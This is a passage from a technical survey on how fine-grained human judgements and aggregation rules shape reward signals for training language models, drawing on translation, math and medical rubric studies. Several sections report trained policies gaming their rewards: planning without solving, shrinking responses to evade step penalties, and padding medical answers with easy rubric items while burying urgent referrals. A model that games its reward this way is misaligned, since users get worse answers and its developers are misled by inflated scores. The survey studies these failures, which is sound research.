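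Existing marks can also mislead people. The researchers planted false error marks on text where no rater had marked an error. Reviewers left 13% of these marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German, and one reviewer left 79%. The same risk applies when an AI system suggests the errors. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024) reports that such suggestions cut the time per marked error from 71 to 31 seconds and made raters agree more with each other and with their own earlier work. It attributes the higher agreement to everyone starting from the same suggestions, so the increase isn't good evidence of accuracy.

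### Skill and time

A rater's skill and patience may matter more than the size of the unit. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, 2026) had new raters judge English–Russian translations that WMT had already evaluated. One group used nearly the same error-marking method as the WMT raters but had to meet stricter language requirements. A second group, of 13 professional translators, used a more detailed method, RATE, which has ten main types of error and five levels of severity.

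| Raters | Median time per passage | Errors marked per passage | Distinct groups among 8 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 2 |
| Stricter selection, similar method | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 6 |
| Professional translators, RATE | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 7 |

The professional raters were more carefully selected than WMT's and used nearly the same method, but they took over four times as long and marked five times as many errors. They marked 90% of the errors that WMT's raters had marked, while WMT's raters had marked only 21% of the errors that the professionals did. Marking more errors doesn't prove that a rater is more accurate, because some of the marks may reflect taste.

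The last column is more informative because it compares the differences between systems with the noise in the ratings. It shows how many groups of systems the overall scores could separate with statistical confidence. The WMT scores put seven of the eight systems in one group, while the other raters could tell most of them apart. Popov and colleagues did not have the same people try both methods, so the table can't show how much RATE itself contributed.

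The professionals scored accuracy and fluency separately. The best machine system scored 83.7 for accuracy and 84.1 for fluency, while the human translation scored 80.8 and 87.1. Both average about 83.9, so an overall score would hide that the machine translation was more accurate and the human translation more fluent.

### Which qualities can be judged in parts

Smaller units are most promising when a rater can find the evidence in one place and check it against a reference such as a source document. Clause judgements did well on planted errors, and raters agreed on them far more often than chance would explain. Even in these cases, the evidence that smaller units beat whole-response ratings is moderate, because Krishna's two sets of raters used different scales and Bologna's physicians found few errors, so they had little to disagree about.

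Relevance, like coherence, depends on how a sentence relates to the rest of the response. A rater who scores sentences separately has to decide how much of the surrounding text to consider, and raters will decide this differently. Bologna and colleagues recommend whole-answer ratings for relevance, and their results support this despite the uncertainty about kappa.

Omissions are even harder to judge reliably. The physicians agreed poorly about whether an answer communicated risks, even when they rated it as a whole. To notice a missing warning, they first had to work out what the answer should have included. The answers written by physicians, which were the shortest, scored 0.78 for correctness when raters judged them whole but 0.99 when they judged the sentences. Bologna and colleagues suspect that the whole-answer raters were biased towards longer answers. But those raters may also have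 marked short answers down for omitting something important, which nobody could detect by judging the sentences one at a time.

Omissions are easier to deal with in translation because the original text shows what the translation should contain. In Popov's interface, a rater can highlight the words in the original that the translator left out. Raters of chatbot answers could similarly divide up the question instead of the answer. For answer B, which covers only half of what the user asked, they would read the whole response and then check separately whether it dealt with each part of the question. Bologna and colleagues suggest a comparable checklist for medical risks but haven't yet tested whether it would make physicians agree.

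## How finer judgements are combined into one score

Most training methods need one number for the whole response, so even correct judgements of its parts must be combined. The formula that combines them is called an *aggregation rule*. Two developers with identical judgements can train towards different responses if they choose different rules.

### Scoring answers A and B

Say raters give +1 to each sound sentence and −1 to each false one. Answer A then has nine sentences at +1 and one at −1, and answer B has four sentences, all at +1. The table shows both answers' scores under six common rules. For the product, a false sentence counts as 0, because two scores of −1 would multiply to +1. The last row uses invented points, with 10 for answering each half of the question and −5 for a false statement.

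| Rule | A | B | Winner | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 8 | 4 | A | Every sound sentence adds value, and enough of them make up for a false one |
| Mean | 0.8 | 1 | B | The share of sound sentences matters, not their number |
| Minimum | −1 | 1 | B | A response is only as good as its worst sentence |
| Product | 0 | 1 | B | Every sentence has to hold for the response to be any use |
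| Any fault fails | Fail | Pass | B | All faults are equally fatal |
| Weighted points | 15 | 10 | A | Someone can price every merit and fault on one scale |

The minimum, the product and the any-fault rule are equivalent when every judgement is yes or no, but the minimum and the product can rank responses differently when scores are graded. For example, a response with two sentences scored 0.9 and 0.5 ranks above one with both scored 0.6 by the product (0.45 to 0.36), but below it by the minimum (0.5 to 0.6).

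The sentence scores don't record that B left half of the question unanswered. A developer can add completeness as a separate term:

score = mean of the sentence scores + w · completeness

With completeness at 1 for A and 0.5 for B, A scores 0.8 + w and B scores 1 + 0.5w, where w is the weight on completeness, so A wins if w is greater than 0.4. Raters could agree perfectly on which sentence is false and how much B left out, but their judgements would give no information about w. Raters may each use their own weights, while a formula applies one visible value of w to every response. Somebody still has to choose that value, and they may never have read the responses.

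### Error weights and length

Summing the scores rewards length. If each true sentence scores +1 and each false one −1, a policy can offset a false sentence by adding another true one, however trivial. Taking the mean has the opposite weakness, because B could delete three of its four sentences and still score a perfect 1.

Translation researchers have dealt with both problems for years in their formulas for scoring marked errors. Freitag and colleagues counted 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error and 25 for a passage too garbled to analyse. To limit the effect of long passages, they had raters mark at most five errors in each. The MQM standard recommended 10 points for a major error, but the team tried values from 1 to 10 and chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking of the systems with the ability to tell them apart. That is a sensible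 way to choose a weight for ranking systems, but the weight doesn't measure how much worse a mistranslation is for a reader than a clumsy phrase.

A more recent scheme, *LQM* (2026), adds a weight of 25 for critical errors and divides by the length of the translation in words, L:

score = max(0, 100 · (1 − sum of error weights / L))

One major error lowers the score to 50 in a 10-word translation, 75 in a 20-word translation, and 95 in a 100-word translation. The formula measures error density, which is useful for comparing systems. It is less suitable for judging harm, because a wrong dose is as dangerous in a long leaflet as in a short one.

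Researchers can at least check whether a conclusion depends on such choices. *Text-Only vs. Image-Aware VLM Judges for Manga Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared two ways of having AI models mark errors in translated comics. The same method gave higher penalties under all four denominators, which included the number of words in the translation and the number of characters in the original.

### When one bad step spoils the rest

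In mathematics, one wrong step can invalidate a whole solution, so researchers usually combine step scores with a minimum or a product. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) trained a reward model on about 800,000 human labels for single steps, then used it to pick the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. The team also had to decide how to count steps that raters had labelled neutral. The table gives the share of problems where the chosen solution was correct.

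| | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The best and worst combinations differ by only four problems. The researchers chose the product of the step scores, which they acknowledged is slightly biased against solutions with more steps. If every step has a 98% chance of being correct, a four-step solution scores 0.92 and a ten-step one 0.82.

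*The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) used the minimum step score as the overall score on principle, because a single error invalidates a proof, even though the mean performed slightly better. The maximum performed badly, as one would expect, since it counts only the best step and ignores errors in the others.

The right rule also depends on what a step score means. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes scores that estimate the chance that a step is correct, for which a product or a minimum makes sense, from scores that estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from that step. The second kind comes from having a model finish the solution many times from the step and counting how often it gets the right answer. Scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.95 would then mean that the chance of success fell and then recovered. Multiplying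 them gives 0.51, although the last score already takes the whole solution into account. In the paper's experiments, using only the last step's score worked much better than the product or the minimum for scores of this kind, but worse for scores learned from human labels.

These comparisons all involve choosing among finished solutions, where sensible rules often perform similarly. The rule can matter much more when it is used to train a policy. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained language models on step scores from a reward model. Reinforcement learning normally credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that point on, but training collapsed almost immediately under this rule. When the team instead credited each step with the lowest of those rewards, the models did about as well as models trained on verified answers, in 30% as many training steps.

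A training example from Cheng and colleagues shows why the sum failed. A model wrote three steps of planning and then six steps of a solution that contained errors. The nine rewards were 0.97, 0.75, 0.99, 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32. The sum credits the first step with all nine rewards, a total of +2.54, and all three planning steps become more probable even though the answer was wrong. The policy learned to plan without solving the problem. Under a softened version of the minimum, all nine steps became less probable, and the first incorrect step's probability fell the most. Training on step scores still had other loopholes. Cheng and colleagues also saw models shorten their responses to a single step or none, which leaves very little for a reward model to penalize.

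### Any unsafe moment

Safety researchers often use the strictest rule. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) had an evaluator watch a complete run of a simulated vehicle or robot, then label each segment unsafe if it contained any unsafe moment and safe otherwise. They expected people to answer less consistently if asked to count the unsafe moments or use their own standard. Because the instructions include the aggregation rule, the rater applies it and nobody has to set a weight.

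The learner then has to work out which moments were unsafe. If the moments are independent, the chance that a segment is safe is the product

P(segment safe) = p₁ · p₂ · … · p_k

where each p is the chance that one moment is safe. For long segments the product collapses towards zero. With 500 moments that are each 99% likely to be safe, it is already below 1%, and training becomes unstable. Chirra and colleagues therefore gave every moment the label of its segment and treated the labels as noisy. A harmless moment that appears in 60 unsafe segments and 40 safe ones then counts as unsafe, because most of its labels say so. The error is on the cautious side, since the method overestimates danger but, given enough feedback, never overlooks it. Only segments of a single moment are certain to remove the error.

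A pass-or-fail rule differs less from other ways of combining scores when developers can adjust the passing mark. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) scores both the individual actions of an agent that operates a computer and the groups those actions belong to. Multiplying the two scores and setting the passing mark at 0.5 gave exactly the same results as averaging them and using a tuned passing mark of 0.8.

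### Overlapping and dependent judgements

A sum treats every judgement as separate, but one mistake often makes an answer fail several criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a rubric for a question about a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The standard formula gives a dose of 780 units of bicarbonate, but the safe course is to start with about 150. An answer that recommends all 780 at once fails the criteria on safe dosing (5 points), on explaining why the correction should be partial (4), and on the calculation (3), which also requires the adjusted dose. It therefore loses 12 of the 22 available points. That may be a fair penalty for a dangerous error, but its size depends on how the rubric's writer divided up the criteria, and a rubric with a single 5-point criterion for dosing would have deducted only 5.

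Errors can also spread through a text. In the labelling instructions of *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paragraph counts as wrong if it relies on an earlier wrong one. Under this rule, if a ten-step solution has an error in step 3 and every later step depends on it, two steps are good and eight are bad, for a sum of −6. A rater who judges each step on its own finds one error, for a sum of +8. The minimum is −1 in both cases. For most of the labels in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, raters stopped at the first wrong step, so they didn't have to decide how to label the steps after it.

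Taking the minimum can be too harsh when a later step repairs an earlier one. If an answer gives a wrong date and corrects it two sentences later, the reader leaves with the right date, but taking the minimum still gives the answer a failing score. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) handles this by using different rules for different situations. In its benchmark of agents' runs, the worst unsafe episode determines the safety label, and an agent that claims to have used a tool without calling it gets the lowest score for planning. But when a tool fails during a run, the score depends on whether the agent notices the failure, diagnoses it and recovers.

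Some criteria only make sense if others hold. An answer shouldn't earn credit for using evidence well if the evidence is invented. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, mark such dependencies between criteria and reduce the credit when a prerequisite is doubtful. For a criterion with one prerequisite, the adjusted score is

q = p · (q₀ + (1 − q₀) · λ)

where p is the judge's score for the criterion, q₀ is the probability that the prerequisite holds, and λ is the share of credit that survives if it doesn't. Lv and colleagues set λ to 0.6 for weak prerequisites and 0.2 for strong ones. If the judge gives "uses evidence well" a score of 0.9, but the chance that the evidence is real is only 0.2, a strong link reduces the score to 0.32. A plain sum would count the full 0.9.

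Lv and colleagues trained two small models this way and averaged the results over medical, writing and legal benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-7B, the plain weighted sum, which ignores dependencies, scored 66.4 and the adjusted sum 72.6. Removing all credit for a criterion whenever its prerequisite failed scored 64.0, lower than the plain sum. The three methods ranked in the same order for Llama-3.1-8B. They attribute the strict version's poor result to errors by the judge, since one wrong "no" on a prerequisite removes the credit for every criterion that depends on it.

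### Points and penalties

Medical benchmarks usually award points. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, consists of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, and the score is

total points of all criteria met / total of the positive points available

with anything outside the range from 0 to 1 cut off. If each half of the question that A and B answer were worth the full 10 points, even the largest possible penalty for A's false sentence would only bring it level with B, at 0.5. The cut-off at zero has a cost in training, because a response with a total of −2 and one with −30 both score 0, and the policy can't learn which is worse.

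Wording a criterion as a reward or a penalty also affects the score. A rubric might give 10 points for naming the right drug and 5 for mentioning its main risk. A response that names the drug but omits the risk would score 10/15, or 0.67. If the second criterion were instead a penalty of 5 for omitting the risk, the same response would score 5/10, or 0.5. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, corrects for this by measuring each score from the lowest total its rubric allows. Both versions then give 0.67.

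Some scoring schemes set penalties so that merits can't easily make up for a serious fault. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) deducts 6 points for a fabricated citation but awards only 5 for getting both the direction and the size of a medical effect right. *GAPS* (2025) goes further and sets the whole score to zero after any critical error.

Whether a benchmark gives partial credit can greatly change how capable a system appears. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports results from several medical benchmarks side by side. HealthBench Professional gives partial credit and adjusts for response length, while PhysicianBench counts a case as passed only if every checkpoint is passed. An agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each of 20 checkpoints would average 95% with partial credit but pass only 36% of cases if every checkpoint were required.

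### Criteria on different scales

Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied AI judges that answer yes or no to each criterion, where the score is

D = log P(yes) − log P(no)

A confident judge produces scores far from zero. Fan and colleagues define a criterion's *reward gain* as the average score of responses that meet it minus the average score of those that don't. If "contains a table" averages +12 when true and −12 when false, its gain is 24. If "has a suitable tone" averages +2 when true and −1 when false, its gain is 3, so the table criterion has eight times as much influence on a plain average of the scores. With Mistral-7B as the judge, gains averaged about 22, with a standard deviation of about 9.

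Rescaling the scores so that every criterion had the same gain made the rankings worse when Fan and colleagues tried it, using true labels that a developer would not normally have. The share of groups of responses ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. When a criterion has a small gain, the judge barely distinguishes good responses from bad ones on it, so dividing by the gain also enlarges the judge's errors. The original unequal scales had apparently weighted the criteria roughly by reliability.

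Graded scores can also make rankings less accurate. Mistral-7B ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the criteria that only the better response met had the larger gains, compared with 86.4% when those criteria had the smaller gains. Fan and colleagues' method keeps the graded scores but caps how far any single criterion can separate two responses, and it ranked responses better than the alternatives they tested. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) instead rescales each criterion's scores within a group of responses, because many criteria produce such similar scores that they hardly affect the ranking. The Mistral-7B results suggest that rescaling could amplify noise where the small differences come from the judge rather than the responses.

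Fan and colleagues define the correct ranking by the number of criteria each response meets, so their accuracy figures depend on the assumption that every criterion is equally important. They show how to recover an equally weighted count from uneven scores, but not whether that count is the right target.

### When majorities contradict each other

A developer with several raters has to combine judgements across raters as well as across criteria, and the order of these two steps can change the verdict. For example, three raters might each accept a response only if it is both accurate and relevant.

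| | Accurate? | Relevant? | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most raters find the response accurate and most find it relevant, yet most reject it, even though no rater has contradicted themselves. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox because courts with several judges face it. Grossi and Pigozzi (2012) describe three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable, which requires both a valid contract and a breach of it. The court can vote on the two premises and derive the verdict, or vote on the verdict directly. With votes like those in the table, the defendant loses under the first procedure and wins under the second.

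The paradox also affects procedures other than majority voting. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) discuss a theorem they proved in 2002. It shows that no procedure can always give consistent answers to connected yes-or-no questions if it accepts every consistent set of individual judgements, gives each person the same influence and treats all the questions alike. The usual solution is to drop the last condition and let either the premises or the conclusion decide.

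A rubric reward that takes a majority on each criterion builds the score from raters' separate judgements, while a whole-response rating uses their overall judgements. The two methods will disagree fairly often. If 70% of raters find a response accurate, 70% find it relevant, and these judgements are independent, three random raters will produce the pattern in the table about 13% of the time.

Having raters vote on each criterion, then deriving the verdict from the results, works well when disagreements are honest mistakes. Suppose a response must be both accurate and relevant to be accepted, and each rater judges each criterion correctly 80% of the time, independently. Three raters will accept a response that meets both criteria 80% of the time if they vote on each criterion, but 70% of the time if they vote only on the verdict. Voting on the criteria does slightly worse when a response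 is accurate but irrelevant, wrongly accepting it 9% of the time rather than 7%. And if raters reject a response for a good reason that isn't among the criteria, their rejection counts only if they vote on the verdict.

Numerical scores can avoid the contradiction. If every rater's overall score is the same weighted sum of their scores for accuracy and relevance, averaging the overall scores gives the same result as averaging the scores for each criterion and then taking the weighted sum. The contradiction can return when raters weigh the criteria differently, as they usually do when nobody gives them weights.

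### Fixed formulas against a judge's overall score

Developers who train on rubrics can combine the criteria with a fixed weighted sum, which Gunjal and colleagues call *explicit aggregation*, or leave the weighing to the AI judge. In the second method, *implicit aggregation*, the judge reads all the criteria and gives the response a single score from 1 to 10.

Gunjal and colleagues compared the explicit and implicit versions by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions. Language models wrote a rubric for each question from a reference answer. The explicit version used hand-set weights: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.9 for avoiding pitfalls, 0.7 for important criteria and 0.3 for optional ones. The implicit version gave the best results overall, beating a judge that scored responses without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench.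 The researchers found fixed weights brittle and hard to tune but easier to interpret, and left the choice to practitioners.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) is a sharper test because it changed the aggregation but kept every criterion's wording. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. *Coverage* is the score on detailed criteria written for each question, like those used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

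| How training combined the criteria | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Groups in which every criterion must hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Judge's overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |

The weighted sum raised coverage but halved appropriateness. Asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the response shouldn't bury the referral in verbose text. Changing the weights didn't help, and making the responses 42% shorter barely helped. Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the loss, and using the judge's overall score recovered nearly 40%.

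The researchers had found the incentive before any training, by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A policy could therefore earn a higher reward by naming one more item, even if it dropped that advice.

When criteria are grouped, meeting one raises the score only if the response also meets the rest of its group. Suppose a group has four criteria and the policy meets each of the other three half the time, independently. Meeting the fourth then completes the group one time in eight. If the policy meets each of the others 90% of the time, meeting the fourth completes the group 73% of the time. The policy therefore gains little from easy, isolated mentions and much more from meeting the last criterion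 a group is missing.

Requiring a response to meet every criterion in the rubric would be too strict. When the researchers merged all the criteria into one all-or-nothing item, about two thirds of the response groups had the same reward for every response, which gave GRPO no training signal. Giving partial credit within each group of related criteria worked about as well as grading the group pass or fail, so the improvement seems to come from judging related criteria together rather than from strictness.

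None of these methods restored appropriateness to the untrained model's 54.1. An AI judge scored both measures, and two judges who saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers. But the harm was limited to certain subjects. Under the weighted sum, appropriateness rose by 16 points in writing and fell by 11 in science, where regrouping the original criteria recovered at most 3 points.

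The results also appear to conflict with those of Lv and colleagues, whose strict rule did worse than a plain sum. The two projects used different strict rules and measured success differently. Lv and colleagues used benchmarks such as HealthBench and WritingBench, which also score responses against lists of criteria, so a policy that has learned to collect easy points can do well on them. The fall in appropriateness appeared only on criteria that the policy had not trained for.

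A judge's overall score did well in both direct comparisons, but it has some of the same problems as whole-response ratings. Nobody can see how the judge weighed the criteria, and its weights may change from one response to the next.

### The case for equal weights

A developer who finds weights hard to justify might give every criterion the same one. The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the classic argument for this in 1979, holding that people are good at choosing which factors matter but poor at combining them. In tasks such as predicting students' grades, putting the relevant factors on a common scale and adding them with equal weights predicted the outcome better than experts' overall judgements did.

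The choice of weights matters less when the criteria are more positively correlated. Suppose two criteria are on the same scale, and one score weighs them equally while another weighs them 3 to 1. If the criteria have a correlation of 0.5, the two scores have a correlation of 0.96, so the choice of weights hardly matters. The correlation between the scores falls to 0.89 if the criteria are uncorrelated, and to 0.76 if the criteria have a correlation of −0.5.

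Freitag's translation rankings are similarly robust to the choice of weights. Doubling the weight of a major error from 5 to 10 would barely change the published rankings, since only systems with average scores within 0.02 points of each other would tie or swap places. Equal weights also worked well in training. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional, the trained model scored 38.8% on HealthBench questions, against 37.2% with the labels. Keeping only the essential criteria gave 34.9%. The differences are small, but they suggest that including enough criteria matters more than weighting them well.

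Dawes's argument is weaker for a reward than for a forecast. He could check his predictions against an outcome, such as the grades students later earned, but most chatbot responses have no recorded outcome to check against. The criteria also often conflict, as they do for A and B, where one answer is more accurate and the other more complete. Finally, a policy in training adapts to the scoring formula, whereas students' test scores stay the same however they are combined. The policy can learn to satisfy the easy criteria without the difficult ones, so criteria that were correlated stop being so, and the choice of weights begins to matter.

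## Whether finer rewards train better models

More reliable judgements don't guarantee a better trained model. Developers can make a reward finer in two ways, and experiments often mix them. They can collect new labels on sentences or criteria, which adds information about what people want, or they can keep one verdict per response and divide it among the tokens, which only changes how much credit each token gets.

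### Fine-Grained RLHF

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, combined the two approaches. Raters read answers that a small language model, T5-large, had written from Wikipedia passages. They marked three types of error:

- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text (one label per clause)
- false or unverifiable facts (one label per sentence)
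- missing information (one label for the whole answer)

The team trained a reward model for each type and used all three in PPO. The reward for token t was

r_t = Σ w_k · R_k(segment that ends at t) − β · log[ π(token t) / π₀(token t) ]

Each error type k has a weight w_k and adds to the sum only if token t ends one of its segments. The clause and sentence models return +1 for no error and −1 for an error, while the completeness model gives a graded score after the last token. With Wu's usual weight of 0.5 for facts, each of the nine true sentences in answer A would receive +0.5 at its last token and the false one would receive −0.5, so PPO would get a signal close to the error.

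Two raters agreed on 83% of clauses, on 92% of sentences, and on whether the answer was complete in 85% of cases. Raters called 75% of the answers incomplete, so two people would agree on completeness about 63% of the time by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance, is only about 0.60 for completeness and 0.66 for clauses. The 15 raters had also been selected with a qualification test, and they could see a human-written answer for reference. Wu and colleagues report that agreement on pairwise comparisons was lower, but give no figure.

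The finer labels took no more time than comparisons. Raters took about six minutes per question, whether they marked and corrected the errors in one answer or compared four answers in six pairs. This makes the study an unusually fair test of how best to use a rater's time.

A reward model trained on the overall comparisons predicted raters' choices only 57.2% of the time, while the completeness model was right on 70.9% of its pairs. Wu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that overall judgements are more ambiguous. But the completeness pairs came from a program that checked how well each answer's content matched the corrected answer, not from raters comparing answers directly. Such labels are probably easier to predict than a person's overall preference. The overall reward model is also a weak baseline, since InstructGPT's reward model reached 69.6% on raters it had not learned from.

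In a human evaluation on 200 questions, the policy trained with finer rewards made fewer factual and relevance errors than the one trained on overall preferences. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with the rest tied. Raters' overall judgments were closer, favoring the first policy in 30.5% of cases and the second in 24.5%, with 45% ties. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least that large would still appear nearly 30% of the time.

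A second experiment isolated the effect of timing. GPT-2 continued prompts that tend to provoke offensive text, and an automatic toxicity detector supplied the reward. One version gave a single reward at the end, while the other rewarded each sentence by how much it lowered the toxicity score of the text so far. The sentence rewards add up to the same total as the single reward, apart from a constant, so the only new information was where the toxicity arose. Toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with sentence rewards, which also made the text more fluent. However, the detector that gave the reward also measured the result, and the outputs were at most 48 tokens long.

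Separate reward models also let developers choose what kind of answer the policy gives by changing the weight on each reward. When Wu and colleagues lowered only the weight on relevance, the average answer became 46% longer. A policy that adds a true sentence with two irrelevant clauses gains 0.5 for the facts and loses the relevance weight twice, so lowering that weight reduces the penalty for such additions.

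| Relevance weight | Net reward for the extra sentence | Average answer length | Clauses scored as relevant | Sentences scored as factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.3 | 75 | 64% | 76% |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | 99 | 51% | 82% |
| 0.2 | +0.1 | 110 | 43% | 86% |

The reward models did the scoring, and the paper gives no unit for length. When the team removed the relevance model, the policy copied long stretches of the passages. Without the factual model, the policy answered directly and invented facts.

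Both language models date from 2019 and have fewer than a billion parameters. The results show that finer human labels can work without taking more of the raters' time, but are weak evidence of how much current models would benefit.

### Labels on the wrong criteria

Finer labels did worse than overall ratings in a study of AI-generated images. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) started with about 5,000 images that people had rated from 1 to 4. One reward model learned to predict the average rating directly. Others predicted up to twelve qualities, such as whether the image was distorted or matched the nouns in the prompt, and combined these predictions in a weighted sum.

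The direct model predicted people's ratings better. Its advantage was even greater for a fixed labelling budget, assuming every label costs the same. People then compared the images that the two kinds of model ranked highest. They chose the direct model's image 25.6% of the time and the finer model's 24.9%, and were unsure the other 49.5%.

A second experiment suggests a reason. Collins and colleagues replaced the human ratings with an artificial rule that rated images good or bad by three qualities: photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. The finer model beat the direct model when it learned exactly those three, and adding the other qualities barely helped. Its accuracy dropped sharply when it learned only qualities that the rule ignored. Unlike a direct model, which can use anything it finds in the image, a model that has to base its score on a list of criteria is limited to that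 list.

Other AI models had supplied all of the finer labels, so mistakes in those labels may partly explain the poor result. But finer labels can take longer to collect. When people compared images, an overall judgement took 53 seconds on average, and separate judgements of eight qualities took 186 seconds in total. Wu's raters avoided this extra time because they marked errors in one answer instead of comparing four.

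### Small edits instead of labels

Wu's raters also wrote corrected answers, which show the words they would change. If a rater changes only the wrong year in answer A, the original and edited versions form a pair that differs in a few tokens, so there is little doubt about why one is better.

*Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposed having people or AI models edit responses to provide training data for a reward model. In the experiment, Claude-2 edited the responses that had lost earlier comparisons. The reward model gave every token a reward and used the average as the response's score in the Bradley–Terry formula. Since most tokens appear in both the original and edited versions, their rewards nearly cancel, and training mainly adjusts the rewards of the edited tokens.

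With ordinary training data, a 7-billion-parameter model won 46.5% of comparisons against an older OpenAI model. The edited pairs raised this to 51.2% with one reward per response and 51.6% with token rewards. The margin of error was 1.8 points, so nearly all of the gain came from the better data. However, token rewards halved the time PPO took to reach its best performance. A Claude model judged the comparisons and may have favoured a policy that had learned from Claude's edits.

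*TLCR* (2024) reports nearly the opposite. The researchers showed GPT-4 both responses from a comparison and had it improve the losing one with as few changes as possible. They labeled the words it removed as negative, the words it added as positive, and the rest as neutral. A second model learned to predict these labels. If its confidence that a token was positive was D, the token's reward was 2D − 1, so a confidence of 0.9 gave a reward of +0.8. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores conversations from 1 to 10, the model trained with token rewards scored 5.04, compared with 4.68 for ordinary PPO. When the researchers used the edited pairs with one reward per response, the score was 4.21.

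The edits therefore helped Xu's policy without token rewards but hurt the policy in *TLCR*. The projects used different starting models, prompts and editing instructions, and neither tested which of these differences mattered. *TLCR* has the advantage of a small human evaluation, in which five people chose the best of four responses to each of 100 prompts. The policy with token rewards got 45% of the votes, compared with the 25% expected if all four policies were equally good.

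Token rewards also created a new loophole. The policy wrote longer responses to collect more positive rewards when the researchers dropped the negative ones, and shorter responses when they dropped the positive ones.

### Dividing one score among the tokens

Human labels for individual sentences or tokens are expensive. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes them as an early proof of concept that can't supply as much data as current training needs. Many researchers have therefore tried to get a finer reward from ordinary whole-response comparisons.

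The simplest methods give each token a share of the final score. A 2024 method sets the shares by attention, the weight the reward model places on each earlier token when it computes its score at the last one. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) divides the score among sentences and then among the tokens in each sentence. In both cases the shares are positive and add up to 1, so the score pushes every token in the same direction. If answer A scores well, its false sentence still gets credit, though perhaps less than the others.

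A method called reward redistribution can give tokens opposite signs. Li, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *R3HF*, ran an ordinary reward model on each unfinished version of the response and rewarded each token by the change in score:

reward for token t = R(text up to t) − R(text up to t − 1)

If answer A's score falls from 1.2 to 0.7 at the false word, that word gets a reward of −0.5. The rewards from any token onwards add up to the final score minus the score of the text before that token. The policy can't change the earlier text when it chooses the token, so subtracting that text's score doesn't change which choice is best. These per-token rewards can only make learning faster or steadier, and they can't reveal an error that the reward model doesn't detect.

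Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three tasks. GPT-4, rather than human judges, compared its responses with those of the model before this training.

| Task | Won and lost, reward at the end | Won and lost, redistributed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 37.5% and 38.0% | 59.5% and 20.5% |
| Summarising | 56.5% and 41.5% | 65.5% and 32.5% |
| Being helpful and harmless | 28.5% and 16.0% | 29.5% and 15.5% |

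The large gain on questions was over a baseline that, as judged by GPT-4, had learned nothing useful. Direct preference optimization treats each response as a unit, yet it won 64.5% of its comparisons on summaries, almost as many as redistribution. On the third task, the difference was negligible.

Two later projects got worse results from similar methods. They used an ordinary reward model to score the text at the end of each sentence or short segment, then trained a policy on these scores. Both policies did worse than ones trained with a single reward at the end of the response, and one did worse than before training. This is unsurprising, since ordinary reward models score unfinished text unreliably. It is unclear why Li's policies did not have this problem.

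### Reward models built for segments

The main goal of both projects was a reward model trained from the start to score parts of a response. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) used segments of up to about twenty tokens. A language model's uncertainty about the next token is usually lower when finishing a phrase than when beginning the next one, so they started a new segment wherever that uncertainty exceeded a threshold.

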